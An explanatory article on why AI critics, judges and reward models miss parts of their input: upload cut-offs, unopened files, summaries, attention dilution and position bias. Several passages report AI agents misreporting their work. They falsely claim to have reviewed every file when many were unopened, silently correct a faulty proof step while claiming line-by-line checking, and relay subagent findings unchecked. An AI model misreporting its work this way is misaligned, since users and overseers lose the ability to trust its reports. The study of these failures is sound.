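# Language models that critique without reading the whole input

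## What an AI critic is and what counts as reading

An AI critic is a language model asked to say what is wrong with a text, an answer or a record of work. Conferences use critics on submitted papers, programmers on code, medical researchers on summaries of patient records, and AI developers on the output of other models. AI peer review now runs "at production scale", according to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of twelve reviewing systems. A critic can save people the work of going through the material themselves, but only if its criticism depends on that material. It often does, but critics also comment on tone or length and ignore the content, claim that something is missing when it is plainly there, or miss a flaw in a part of the text that had no effect on their verdict.

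*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a review of a paper that projects air pollution in China. The projections use CMIP6, a collection of climate-model runs, and such models tend to underestimate fine-particle concentrations in heavily polluted regions. The paper corrects for this bias with Equation 5, which adjusts the modelled concentrations against measurements from 2012 to 2017, and describes the procedure in seven lines of text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the paper and objected that it made no such correction, quoting as evidence a sentence from the paper about calculating future concentrations. An expert who checked the review replied with the line numbers where the correction appears. The objection would have been a good one against a paper that ignored the bias, so a reader without the manuscript open has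 little reason to doubt it.

### Critics, judges and reward models

AI critics vary widely in what they are given to read. At the AI conference AAAI-26, all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which received each paper as a PDF and as a plain-text conversion. It went through the paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness, significance), drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. The final review listed strengths and weaknesses, with no score or recommendation. Kim and colleagues studied reviewers that were agents, meaning models that open files and run programs as they go. Each had access to the main text, supplementary files, figures and submitted code, and had to return at most five criticisms with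 quotations as evidence. The manuscripts averaged 8,820 words. The median paper came with 18 code files, and one came with 8,285, so access to a folder is a poor guide to how much of it shaped the review.

A judge is a language model that returns a verdict: a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers, with or without reasons. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, use the word more broadly, for any program that examines a system's output, decides whether it is acceptable and identifies its faults, which would also cover critics. The narrower sense is useful because a verdict can be right even when the reasons given with it are wrong. In software, judges decide whether code contains a security hole, the task examined in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026). In medicine, they grade summaries of patient records. *Artificial Authority*,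 a survey of such judges, cites a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a small OpenAI model took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes. The model's scores agreed with the clinicians' at 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* points out that hospital bodies may consult such scores when choosing between AI products.

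A reward model produces scores that are used to train another model or to choose among its outputs. The older design, which *RRC* (2026) calls discriminative, passes a prompt and an answer through a language model and turns the final internal state into a single number. It gives no reasons, so its output doesn't show what the score was based on. A generative reward model writes an assessment first and derives the reward from that, so it is a judge used in training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, also distinguish models that score only the finished answer from models that score each step of the reasoning. Either way, training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so it does nothing to remove flaws that don't change the score.

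### Tokens, the context window and attention

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, while a chemical name or a line of code may take many. Ordinary prose averages about four tokens for every three words. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected review comments on 217 papers. The median paper length was 8,500 tokens in language processing, 9,100 in machine learning and 14,400 in the natural sciences.

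The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens. It has to hold the instructions, the paper, any files the model has opened and whatever the model has written so far. The largest windows now hold a million tokens or more, many times the length of a single paper. The material may still not fit if the paper comes with supplements and code, or if some component of the system has a smaller limit. *PremiseCheck*, for instance, cuts off every paper at 24,000 tokens for its low-cost checking model. The delivered text is the part of the material that enters the window. If a system replaces a long document with a summary, the delivered text is the summary.

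Attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw on the tokens in its window. Each time the model produces a token, it uses a fixed formula to assign a weight to every earlier token, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. It repeats this many times, both in parallel and in successive layers, with different weights each time. In the standard design, every token delivered to the model is therefore available at every step. But the weights are shares of a fixed total, and a passage's share can be too small to make any practical difference. Even a large share is only weak evidence that the passage affected the output, because later layers may discard the information that earlier ones gathered.

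### Reading as an effect

If neither presence in the window nor attention settles whether a critic has read something, we can look at the output. A critic has used a passage if its critique changes when the passage is changed in a way that should alter the critique. The used text is the part of the delivered text for which this holds. For example, deleting Equation 5 and its explanation from the air-quality paper makes the complaint about an uncorrected bias true. If the critic makes the same complaint with and without the equation, it has not used the equation, regardless of which files it opened.

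Many edits should leave a critique unchanged. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves what is being judged, and must change when an edit changes it. The paper tested this on judgments of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Reordering the claim's clauses should not affect the verdict, but turning a statement about one river basin into a statement about all basins should. A judge that never changes its verdict meets the first condition perfectly, and one that changes it at every edit meets the second, so neither measure is meaningful without the other. Across seven judges, verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. This shows that a judge can be very stable and still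 miss most of the changes that should affect its verdict, but the edits were deliberately small, often a word or two, so the second figure does not estimate how often a judge would overlook a whole calibration procedure.

In this test, an edit counts as having an effect only if the critique changes more than it would between two runs on the unedited text, because models often give different answers to the same input. A pass-or-fail verdict can also hide an effect, since a text may drop from a comfortable pass to a narrow one. Chen and colleagues asked for a graded score and applied the cut-off themselves.

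Sometimes a critic quotes a passage and then judges as if it were not there. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave judges factual claims with a complete set of evidence and allowed them to answer that the evidence conflicts. In one condition, the judge had to list the evidence for and against the claim before ruling. On claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of them its own list included evidence against the verdict. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts. These judges used the opposing evidence to write the list, which would have been different without it, but apparently not to reach the verdict. A claim that a critic used a passage therefore has to specify which output it used the passage for, and a quotation in the comments is weak evidence that the passage affected the score.

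Some of these cases are ambiguous. One of Xu's claims is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes it for healthy people, with a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges answered "refuted". The qualification may have played no part in that verdict, or the judges may have considered it and treated it as a minor exception, which many people would find reasonable. Deleting the qualification and checking whether the verdict or the confidence changes would help to distinguish these two explanations. No human review has confirmed the dataset's labels.

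A lucky guess is easier to classify, because by the test a guesser has not used the passage. But counting right verdicts on unedited texts will not reveal the guessing. When only two answers are possible, a random guess is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found flawed critiques behind 20 to 30% of correct preferences, even in models that were then among the best. In their example, a model prefers the better of two answers on the French Revolution because of its structure, and calls both answers factually correct. The human critic preferred the same answer because the other one contained historical errors. Correcting those errors would change nothing in the model's stated reasons. The measure is somewhat harsh, because it counts a critique as flawed when its main points differ from the human's, and a sound critique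 can differ. A guess may also do better than chance. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained simple classifiers on only the grading criteria, and these predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance without access to the answers being judged.

A critic can also use a passage and misunderstand it. It might, for instance, take a column of standard deviations for standard errors and complain that the estimates are too uncertain to support the conclusion. If the numbers were small enough, it would drop the complaint. If the heading were changed from "standard deviation" to "standard error", the complaint would become true, but the critic would make it under either heading. So it used the numbers and not the heading. Mistakes of roughly this sort do occur. Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey reported errors in reading some equations and tables, according to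 Biswas and colleagues. A good many misunderstandings probably consist of using one passage and neglecting a smaller one beside it, and whether the critic read the table then depends on how finely the table is divided.

### Three failures that look alike

A critique may be bad because the critic never received the relevant text, received it but didn't use it, or used it and misjudged it. From outside, a person can see only the symptoms: a missed flaw, a false absence claim (a statement that the text lacks something it contains), a generic comment that would fit almost any text, or a verdict that stays the same when the content changes.

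| Failure | Usual symptoms | Effect of editing the passage in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Not delivered | Missed flaws, false absence claims, generic comments if little text arrived | None, because the edit never reaches the critic |
| Delivered and not used | The same | None, although the edited passage is in the window |
| Used and misjudged | Missed flaws, or specific comments with the wrong meaning or weight | The critique moves, to a wrong conclusion |

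Kumar and colleagues give an example of failed delivery. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system that answers from retrieved passages replied that the passages did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this fluent, suitably cautious reply found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the three passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A better judge would not have solved the problem, because the reply alone does not show whether its claim about the passages is true. Background knowledge can sometimes fill such a gap, but not reliably.

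A judge's verdict can stay the same when it should change. For each of 493 medical conversations, Bagaria and colleagues had one model write an answer that met a given criterion and another that violated it, then had a judge assess both. The verdict reversed as it should in 37.7% of pairs. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and some pairs may not have differed as intended, so the figure is little evidence about current systems. It also doesn't show whether the judge made no use of the difference or detected it and misapplied the criterion. The judge's written reasons might help distinguish these cases, because if they change with the answer while the verdict stays the same, the judge used the text for something.

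Generic comments are the least informative symptom. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), five of 31 reviews that a Llama model wrote for *Nature Communications* papers collapsed into strings of short praise, and one ended with 64 such sentences in a row. The input may never have reached the model, it may have had no effect on the review, or the problem may equally have been only in generating the text.

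Telling the failures apart matters in practice because their remedies differ. Supplying the missing passages corrected the judge's error in the building-cost case, but it would not help the judges in Xu's experiment, which already had all the evidence in the window. For the air-quality review, Kim and colleagues blame delivery, saying that an agent working through many files reaches its length limit and summarises what it has, losing details. This is plausible, and Equation 5 might therefore have been in the window earlier but gone by the time the model wrote its complaint. But a model with the equation still in its window could have written the same complaint. Settling the question would require a log of what the window held when the model wrote the complaint and, if the equation was there, a second run with the equation deleted.

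## Text that never reaches the critic

Text can get lost at several points between a file on disk and the critic's context window. An upload tool may cut the file short, an agent may not open it, a search may fetch the wrong part, or a summary may replace it. The critic can usually detect the loss only if the software adds a notice, and even then its review may not mention the missing text.

### Cut-offs in upload tools and file readers

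LibreChat, a chat program, has a feature for showing a model a whole document instead of selected passages. According to LibreChat's *Upload Files as Text*, the program by default cuts each file's text at 100,000 tokens without warning. The critic then receives what looks like a shorter document. A sentence that breaks off in the middle would suggest that text is missing, but not how much. LibreChat handles scans more safely. A scanned PDF has no text to extract, so without character-recognition software the upload fails with a message that explains why.

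ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text into the model's context window, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. If a single document is longer, its first 110,000 tokens go in. The rest goes only to a search index, from which the system fetches passages that seem relevant to the user's prompt. With several documents, the system divides half of the allowance evenly and the other half in proportion to how much of each document remains. Suppose someone uploads a 20,000-token paper with a 280,000-token supplement. The whole paper goes in, along with roughly 30% of the supplement, and the critic sees passages from the rest only if a search retrieves them. The system also ignores images embedded in any file other than a PDF, so a critic may receive a slide deck without its charts.

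These figures assume a window of 128,000 tokens, and OpenAI warns that they may change. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Character and Word Limits*, a third-party guide, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the newer GPT-6 models when programmers call them directly, but between 27,000 and 400,000 in ChatGPT, depending on the plan and mode. The upload limit for a text file is 2 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, so a successful upload doesn't mean that the model received the whole file. A typical research paper fits within all of these limits, but books, code repositories and long patient records often don't. When software keeps only the beginning of a document, it drops the appendices and supplementary methods, which often contain the answer to a reviewer's objection.

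Users also report cut-offs well below the documented limits, but these reports are anecdotes. In *GPT-5.1 silently truncates uploaded documents*, a December 2025 post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes uploading a 346 KB file. The model apparently used only the first 30 to 60 KB and replied that it had read everything. Later in the thread, the reported limit is about 100 KB. The user cites four chatbots as confirming the fault, but their quoted replies are mostly opinions about how serious it is. The model may also have received the whole file but used only part of it.

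Coding agents, which open files with their own tools, tend to get better warnings. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, handles a file too long to read in one go. The reading tool returns the first part with a notice of how much the model has received and how to get the rest. The file reader in another coding agent, Kilo Code, gives the number of lines shown and the total. A critic with such a notice in its window has the information it needs to keep reading or to disclose the gap. Before the model edits a file, Claude Code checks that the model has read it, and a partial read doesn't count. The check applies only to edits, so it wouldn't stop a model from reviewing a file after seeing only the first part.

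Some tools fail without reporting an error. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's search tool returned "No files found" when it couldn't process a search pattern, even if the text was there. A critic that used such a pattern to search a repository for a security check could reasonably have reported that the check was missing.

### Files the agent never opens

A model can leave a file unread even when the file is available and fits in its context window. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief on each. The collections included a billing service's code and a set of mathematical proofs. Even the largest collection took up only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models.

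A file counted as opened if the output of any of the agent's tools included at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Claude Fable 5 did best, opening every file in 47 of 100 runs, while Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.6-terra each did so in 18. In 17.8% of the runs where agents opened every file, they still read less than half of the lines.

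The researchers planted between one and four errors in each collection and checked that a model could find each one when given only the relevant files. The agent reported an error 83.2% of the time when it had received all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The agents chose what to open, so this isn't a randomised comparison, but a difference this large is unlikely to have another explanation.

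Unlike a critic given a silently shortened file, these agents could have identified what they had missed from their own tool calls, which were part of their input. The 67.9% overall rate of incomplete reviews is not an estimate for agent reviews in general. Smyth and colleagues built large, nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### What a missing source costs

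Kumar and colleagues, whose building-cost example appeared above, tested whether a strong critic can make up for missing text with general knowledge. They gave each of three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) the same output with and without its source. The judges' prices spanned a 10- to 17-fold range.

One test used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the errors. Judges were scored by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of complaints that point at a real error) and runs from 0 to 1. The best judge without the source scored 0.217, and a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336. Another test used 1,100 factual claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves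 alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Supplying the document therefore added about 0.2, while the choice of judge made a difference of at most 0.022 when the document was missing.

Without the source, the judges flagged 73 to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25 to 57% when they had it. A critic that lacks the text may therefore produce more criticism, which a reader could easily mistake for thoroughness.

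All three authors work at a company, Hosho, and no person checked the scoring. They wrote down their predictions before each run, but in a repository that outsiders could not inspect. Of the 81 tested predictions, 32 met the numerical threshold they had set, and 50 went in the expected direction. Many of the failures were quantitative predictions from a theory of regulation that the paper takes as its starting point. The contrast between judges with and without the source held up, and the figures above rest on the datasets' own labels and scoring rules. The gap will probably persist with stronger models, for the reason the building-cost example showed.

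### Retrieving the right passages

Systems that search a document give the model only the passages that match the search. According to OpenAI, GPT-series models in ChatGPT Enterprise run one search per prompt, and o-series reasoning models typically run two or three. This suits a specific question, such as one about a company's early-retirement policy, but a request to find what is wrong with a 400-page report gives the search much less to match.

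A search can also return the wrong material. To test the effect, Kumar and colleagues replaced each source with one of the same length from another item. The judge then flagged more of the answer, making 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 when it had the right one. Irrelevant material did much less harm when the right source was also there. Placing it among as many as ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points.

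A judge that saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, kept 98% of its recall (0.908 against 0.927 with the whole source). False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the test missed the bar set in advance. The sentences were selected using the claims that the judge was going to check. Many critics have no such list. A critic looking for any kind of fault in a long report can't select passages by their relevance to a problem it hasn't yet identified.

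A simple change to the format also helped. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required a citation for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88, and recall fell by half a percentage point.

These recall figures are less reliable than the previous section's comparisons with and without a source, because they depend on a small language model to decide whether each complaint pointed at a marked error. In the main RAGTruth comparison, providing the source raised recall by 26 points when measured this way, but lowered it by 3 points when measured by a stricter method based on overlapping quotations. The stricter method gave credit for quoting the faulty words even if the complaint was about something else, which favoured judges that quoted almost everything.

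A correct sample answer is a poor replacement for the source when many answers would be acceptable. On news summaries, a judge given the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a human-written summary lowered this to 0.618, apparently because the judge criticized accurate sentences that the human summary didn't cover. On questions with a single correct answer, supplying that answer helped.

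### Chunks judged separately

Some review tools avoid length limits by splitting a document into chunks. A model comments on each chunk without access to the others, and the tool combines the comments. A critic that receives only an essay's introduction may accuse the author of jumping to conclusions, even though the arguments come in the second half. A critic may also mistake a line from a fictional scenario for a factual claim if the sentence introducing the scenario is in the previous chunk. Telling the critic that it has a fragment should make it more cautious, but it still can't determine whether the author defends a claim later.

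A common fix is to give a model the full document and all the comments in a final pass, and have it remove the comments that the rest of the document answers. This requires a context window large enough for the whole text, and the model can make mistakes. The final pass also does not find flaws that no single chunk reveals. If chapters 2 and 9 contradict each other but are sound on their own, critics that read them separately will not comment on the contradiction, and the final pass only reviews existing comments. Smyth and colleagues planted several such errors across files and confirmed that a model given only some of the necessary files did not report the problem.

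Even so, dividing the work can be better than relying on one agent that skips files. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues compared 600 runs in which agents had to work alone with 600 in which they had to delegate to subagents, which are further model instances with their own context windows. The main agent then combined the findings. Delegation raised the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3% and the share of planted errors reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. On these tasks, the extra coverage evidently outweighed whatever the subagents lost by seeing only part of the material.

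### Summaries in place of the text

When an agent's window fills up, the software may replace earlier material with a summary. The bias correction in the air-quality paper may have disappeared this way before the agent wrote its complaint. The agent may still have a record of opening a file but no longer have its contents. It can then truthfully report that it read the file, even though the detail it needed was gone when it wrote the review. The coverage figures of Smyth and colleagues would not reflect this loss, because they include every line that ever entered the window.

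When Claude Code's main model requests a page through its web tool, a small, fast model usually reads the page and answers a question about it. The main model receives only the answer. Anthropic calls this "lossy by design" and warns that if the answer says a page doesn't mention something, the reason may be that the question didn't cover it. The main model can repeat the request with a narrower question or download the page, but it may have no reason to do either because the answer doesn't show which details are missing.

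Even an accurate summary of the source may not help a judge. Kumar and colleagues had a judge restate the source before checking summaries of long documents. The restatements were largely faithful, yet accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665. Accuracy fell further when the judge restated the scoring instructions instead, so the extra step may explain the drop as much as anything the restatements left out.

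### Acting on feedback from a critic that lacks the text

A person can ignore a bad critique, but many systems automatically revise their output in response to one. Kumar and colleagues measured what happens when the critic in such a loop lacks the material it needs. Their main test used writing instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required word. A model wrote a response, a judge listed its faults, and the model revised it. The program then counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the revised responses met.

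In this test, the judge without the source (the "blind" judge) saw only the response, not the instruction or a list of the kinds of requirement that might apply. The revising model still had the instruction. The researchers repeated the loop on factual questions, where the blind judge saw the question but not the supporting text, and on arithmetic problems, where it saw the worked solution but not the problem.

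| After one round of revision | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Exact result from an automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the writing task, the model fixed 90 unmet requirements after feedback from the blind judge but broke 331 that it had already met. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. With the feedback, then, it broke about six times as many requirements and fixed no more. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had wrongly flagged the requirement. In the other 146, the model broke it while changing something else. Over successive rounds, the share of requirements met in a sample of 300 responses fell from 85% to 73%,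 then to 71% and 68%.

A judge that sees only the response is an extreme case, since most deployed critics also see the user's request. In a follow-up, the judge saw the request with the checkable requirements removed, as if they were in a separate set of instructions, and the share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. The result doesn't hold for every task. On factual questions, the blind judge's feedback did about as much harm as the bare instruction to revise, and on arithmetic the bare instruction did far more harm. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, feedback without the source again lowered scores on all three tasks, and feedback with the source raised them.

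### Claims to have read everything

A reader could allow for missing text if the critic disclosed it. Smyth and colleagues asked their agents to report the scope of each review, and the instructions did not encourage them to hide gaps. A language model then compared each report with the record of which files the agent had opened. When agents left files unopened, they explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of cases, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in 19.6%. The share of these cases in which the agent misled, by false claim or omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

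Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted errors, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 76.8%, partly because admissions were most common on the proofs, where the errors were especially hard to find. Readers can therefore take an admission as a sign that there is more to check, but not as a sign of a better review.

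When agents had to use subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reviews fell from about 276 to 183 out of 600.

The researchers suggest that training may encourage false claims of completeness. If a grader sees only the final report, a confident account of finished work may score higher than an honest account of partial work. They didn't test this, but OpenAI has similarly explained false claims by its earlier model o3. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

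AI developers now report on the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic includes a score for false claims of completion in its 2026 cards and acknowledges there that Claude Opus 5 can pass on what subagents tell it without checking. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists exaggerated claims of success among the misbehaviours found in coding work.

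Making a false claim about text the model never received is a separate fault from losing the text. Suppose a user uploads a scanned article and asks for a quotation, but the software gives the model no readable text. The model might say that the text is missing, or it might invent a quotation. Better character recognition would solve the problem for that article, but the model could still invent a quotation the next time a file fails to arrive.

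Even when a model receives the whole text, its claim to have read it may be false. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In the runs where it did, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change. It also reported that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. A log of opened files would have supported the model's claim to have read the proof, because the whole proof was in its context window.

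## How length and position weaken the use of a text

How much a critic uses a passage in its context window depends partly on the amount of surrounding text and the passage's position. Both effects are related to how attention distributes its weights.

### The attention formula

A model performs attention in many small parallel units called heads, with a set of them in every layer. For the token the model is currently processing, a head computes a list of numbers called a query. For each token it can draw on, including the current one, it computes a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. The score of token i, written sᵢ, measures how well its key matches the query. To get it, the head multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the square root of the list's length. The weight of token i is then

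aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_N))

where N is the number of available tokens and e is about 2.718. The exponential turns a modest lead in score into a large lead in weight, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose one relevant token scores 8 points higher than n other tokens, which all have the same score. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the other tokens' scores to 0, and each then adds e^0 = 1 to the denominator. The relevant token's weight is e^8/(e^8 + n), where e^8 is about 2,981. With 1,000 other tokens the weight is about 0.75, and with 100,000 it is about 0.03.

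| Other tokens | Weight with a lead of 8 | Weight with a lead of 12 | Weight with a lead of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

When the text becomes a hundred times longer, the relevant token keeps the same attention weight only if its score lead over the other tokens grows by about 4.6. Real scores also vary, so a longer text is more likely to contain an irrelevant token that happens to score high.

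The example shows how length can dilute attention, but it doesn't predict how well models perform. Training can increase the lead, and with a lead of 16 the dilution hardly matters even at 100,000 tokens. A large model has thousands of heads, and a token that gets almost no weight in one may get most of the weight in another. Information also moves between tokens from layer to layer. If a paper's discussion refers back to a bias correction, the tokens of that sentence may carry information about the correction, which a critic can use without giving the equation itself much weight.

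### Neutral text and rival statements

The formula also implies the kind of surrounding text matters, because a few tokens with high scores can take as much weight as thousands with low ones. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this on five small open models. Each input contained a statement giving a secret code, such as the code of "the river", and the model had to complete a sentence with that code. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed at 0.96 or higher when the statement was surrounded by 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when other statements about secret codes filled the same space.

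Most of this drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the river. Across the five models, on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 0.97 without such a statement and between 0.25 and 0.52 with one or more. Codes for other things made little difference. But nothing marks one of the river's codes as the right one, so a careful person would also have to guess. This makes the low accuracy weaker evidence of misplaced attention than it first appears.

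Liu also recorded how much attention the correct statement received. Attention explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how badly the models did, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B tolerated a loss of about half the attention it gave the statement in a short input, then failed abruptly. In inputs with no rival code, however, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation. Liu measured the attention weights without changing them, so the study doesn't establish that the loss of attention caused the errors.

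Research papers contain many near-duplicates, such as a quantity that appears in the abstract, a table and the discussion, sometimes with different values. A critic should report such a conflict. Liu's models had to choose one value, so the test is weak evidence of whether a critic would notice that two values disagree.

### Sparse attention

Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention reduces this by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. These may be the most recent few thousand, or a set selected by a scoring step that takes less computation.

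This limits dilution. If a head selects 2,000 other tokens along with the relevant one from the example above, the relevant token keeps a weight of about 0.6, however long the text is. But if the head doesn't select the relevant token, that token's weight is exactly zero, so the head can't use it at that moment even though it is in the context window. The model may still get the missed content through another head that selects it, or get some of it through tokens that drew on it earlier.

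### Why position matters

One proposed cause of position effects is the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Text early in a paper has more opportunities to influence the rest because more tokens can draw on it. The mask also makes the model process a methods section without the results that follow. When the model reaches the results, it can draw on the methods but can't process them again in light of the results. Similarly, if the instructions come after the paper, the model processes the whole paper without them.

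Position encodings are another likely cause. The score formula ignores word order, so models need a way to represent each token's position. A common method, rotary position embedding, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, which makes the score depend on the distance between the two tokens. Heads can learn to favour nearby tokens, which gives text near the end of the input an advantage. Distances longer than those in training cause further problems. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that models with this encoding do not work reliably beyond their training length unless developers adapt them.

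The start of the input also receives attention for a reason unrelated to its content. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the first few tokens. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. They make attention maps hard to interpret, because heavy attention to a document's opening may not reflect what it says.

Tang and colleagues tested how much correcting for position could improve accuracy. Their inputs held about 166 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. Moving the documents that received the most attention to the end raised accuracy from 73% to 95% in one model and from 36% to 47% in another. For the second model, adjusting the attention scores for position before sorting gave 56%, but repeating the unadjusted sort five times gave 71%. So position made a large difference, but correcting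 for a general bias toward certain positions recovered only part of the lost accuracy. An automated research system did most of this work, on models from the Llama 2 generation, and it tuned the correction on the same questions it used for the reported results.

### From "Lost in the Middle" to current models

The best-known study of position is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a set of documents, only one of which answered a question, and varied that document's position. According to the summary in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026), accuracy was highest when the relevant text was at the beginning or end, and lower when it was in the middle. Accuracy also fell as the input grew, even in models built for long inputs. With GPT-3.5, accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points when the relevant document was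 in the middle.

The effect of position is now much smaller. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with eight newer models, using 20 documents per question and 500 questions in each of four languages. It placed the right document at five different positions and measured the gap between the best and worst positions. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The gap was often larger in the other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

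Most models still did somewhat better when the document was at either end. But a gap of 2.1 points is only about ten answers out of 500, and the best and worst of five results will differ somewhat by chance alone. With DeepSeek's thinking mode, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, accuracy was nearly the same at every position. When the researchers examined questions on which thinking had helped, they attributed 38% of them to the non-thinking mode's failure to reconcile conflicting documents and 28% to its failure to pick out the most relevant one.

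Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) also found no notable effect of position in a simpler test where 18 models had to find one sentence placed at any of 11 points in a long text. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if customers believe that long inputs work badly, but this finding doesn't serve that interest.

Neither result rules out larger effects on harder material. Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with randomly chosen documents, which are easier to dismiss than documents on the same subject. Twenty documents are also a short input compared with a code repository or a long patient record.

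### From finding a fact to judging a text

In all these tests, the question specifies what to look for, unlike a request to find what is wrong with a paper. Chroma's results suggest that this difference matters, because performance fell faster with input length when the question and answer were less similar in meaning. A model judging a paper also has to decide how much each passage matters, and it may give an error on page 12 less weight than one on page 1 even if it finds both just as easily.

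In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) studied this second step. They took passages from Wikipedia and altered one sentence in each by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. Seven models then scored how similar the original and altered versions were in meaning, from 0 to 100. The altered sentence had up to nine sentences before it and up to nine after it, so no document had more than 19 sentences.

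Two of the models penalised early changes noticeably more than late ones. When the surrounding text was the original article, scores were lower for changes in the first half than in the second, by up to 5.3 points for GPT-4o and up to 6.0 for Gemma 4. For Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three GPT-5.6 models, the difference was about one point or less. The bias also appeared in documents of five sentences or fewer, where dilution over a long input can't explain it.

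The instructions also affected the position bias. When the researchers removed the prompt's descriptions of what scores in each quarter of the scale should mean, Gemma's bias for negated sentences fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. Replacing the surrounding sentences with text from an unrelated article reversed GPT-4o's bias for two of the three kinds of change. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and assume the figure will hold for other prompts and documents.

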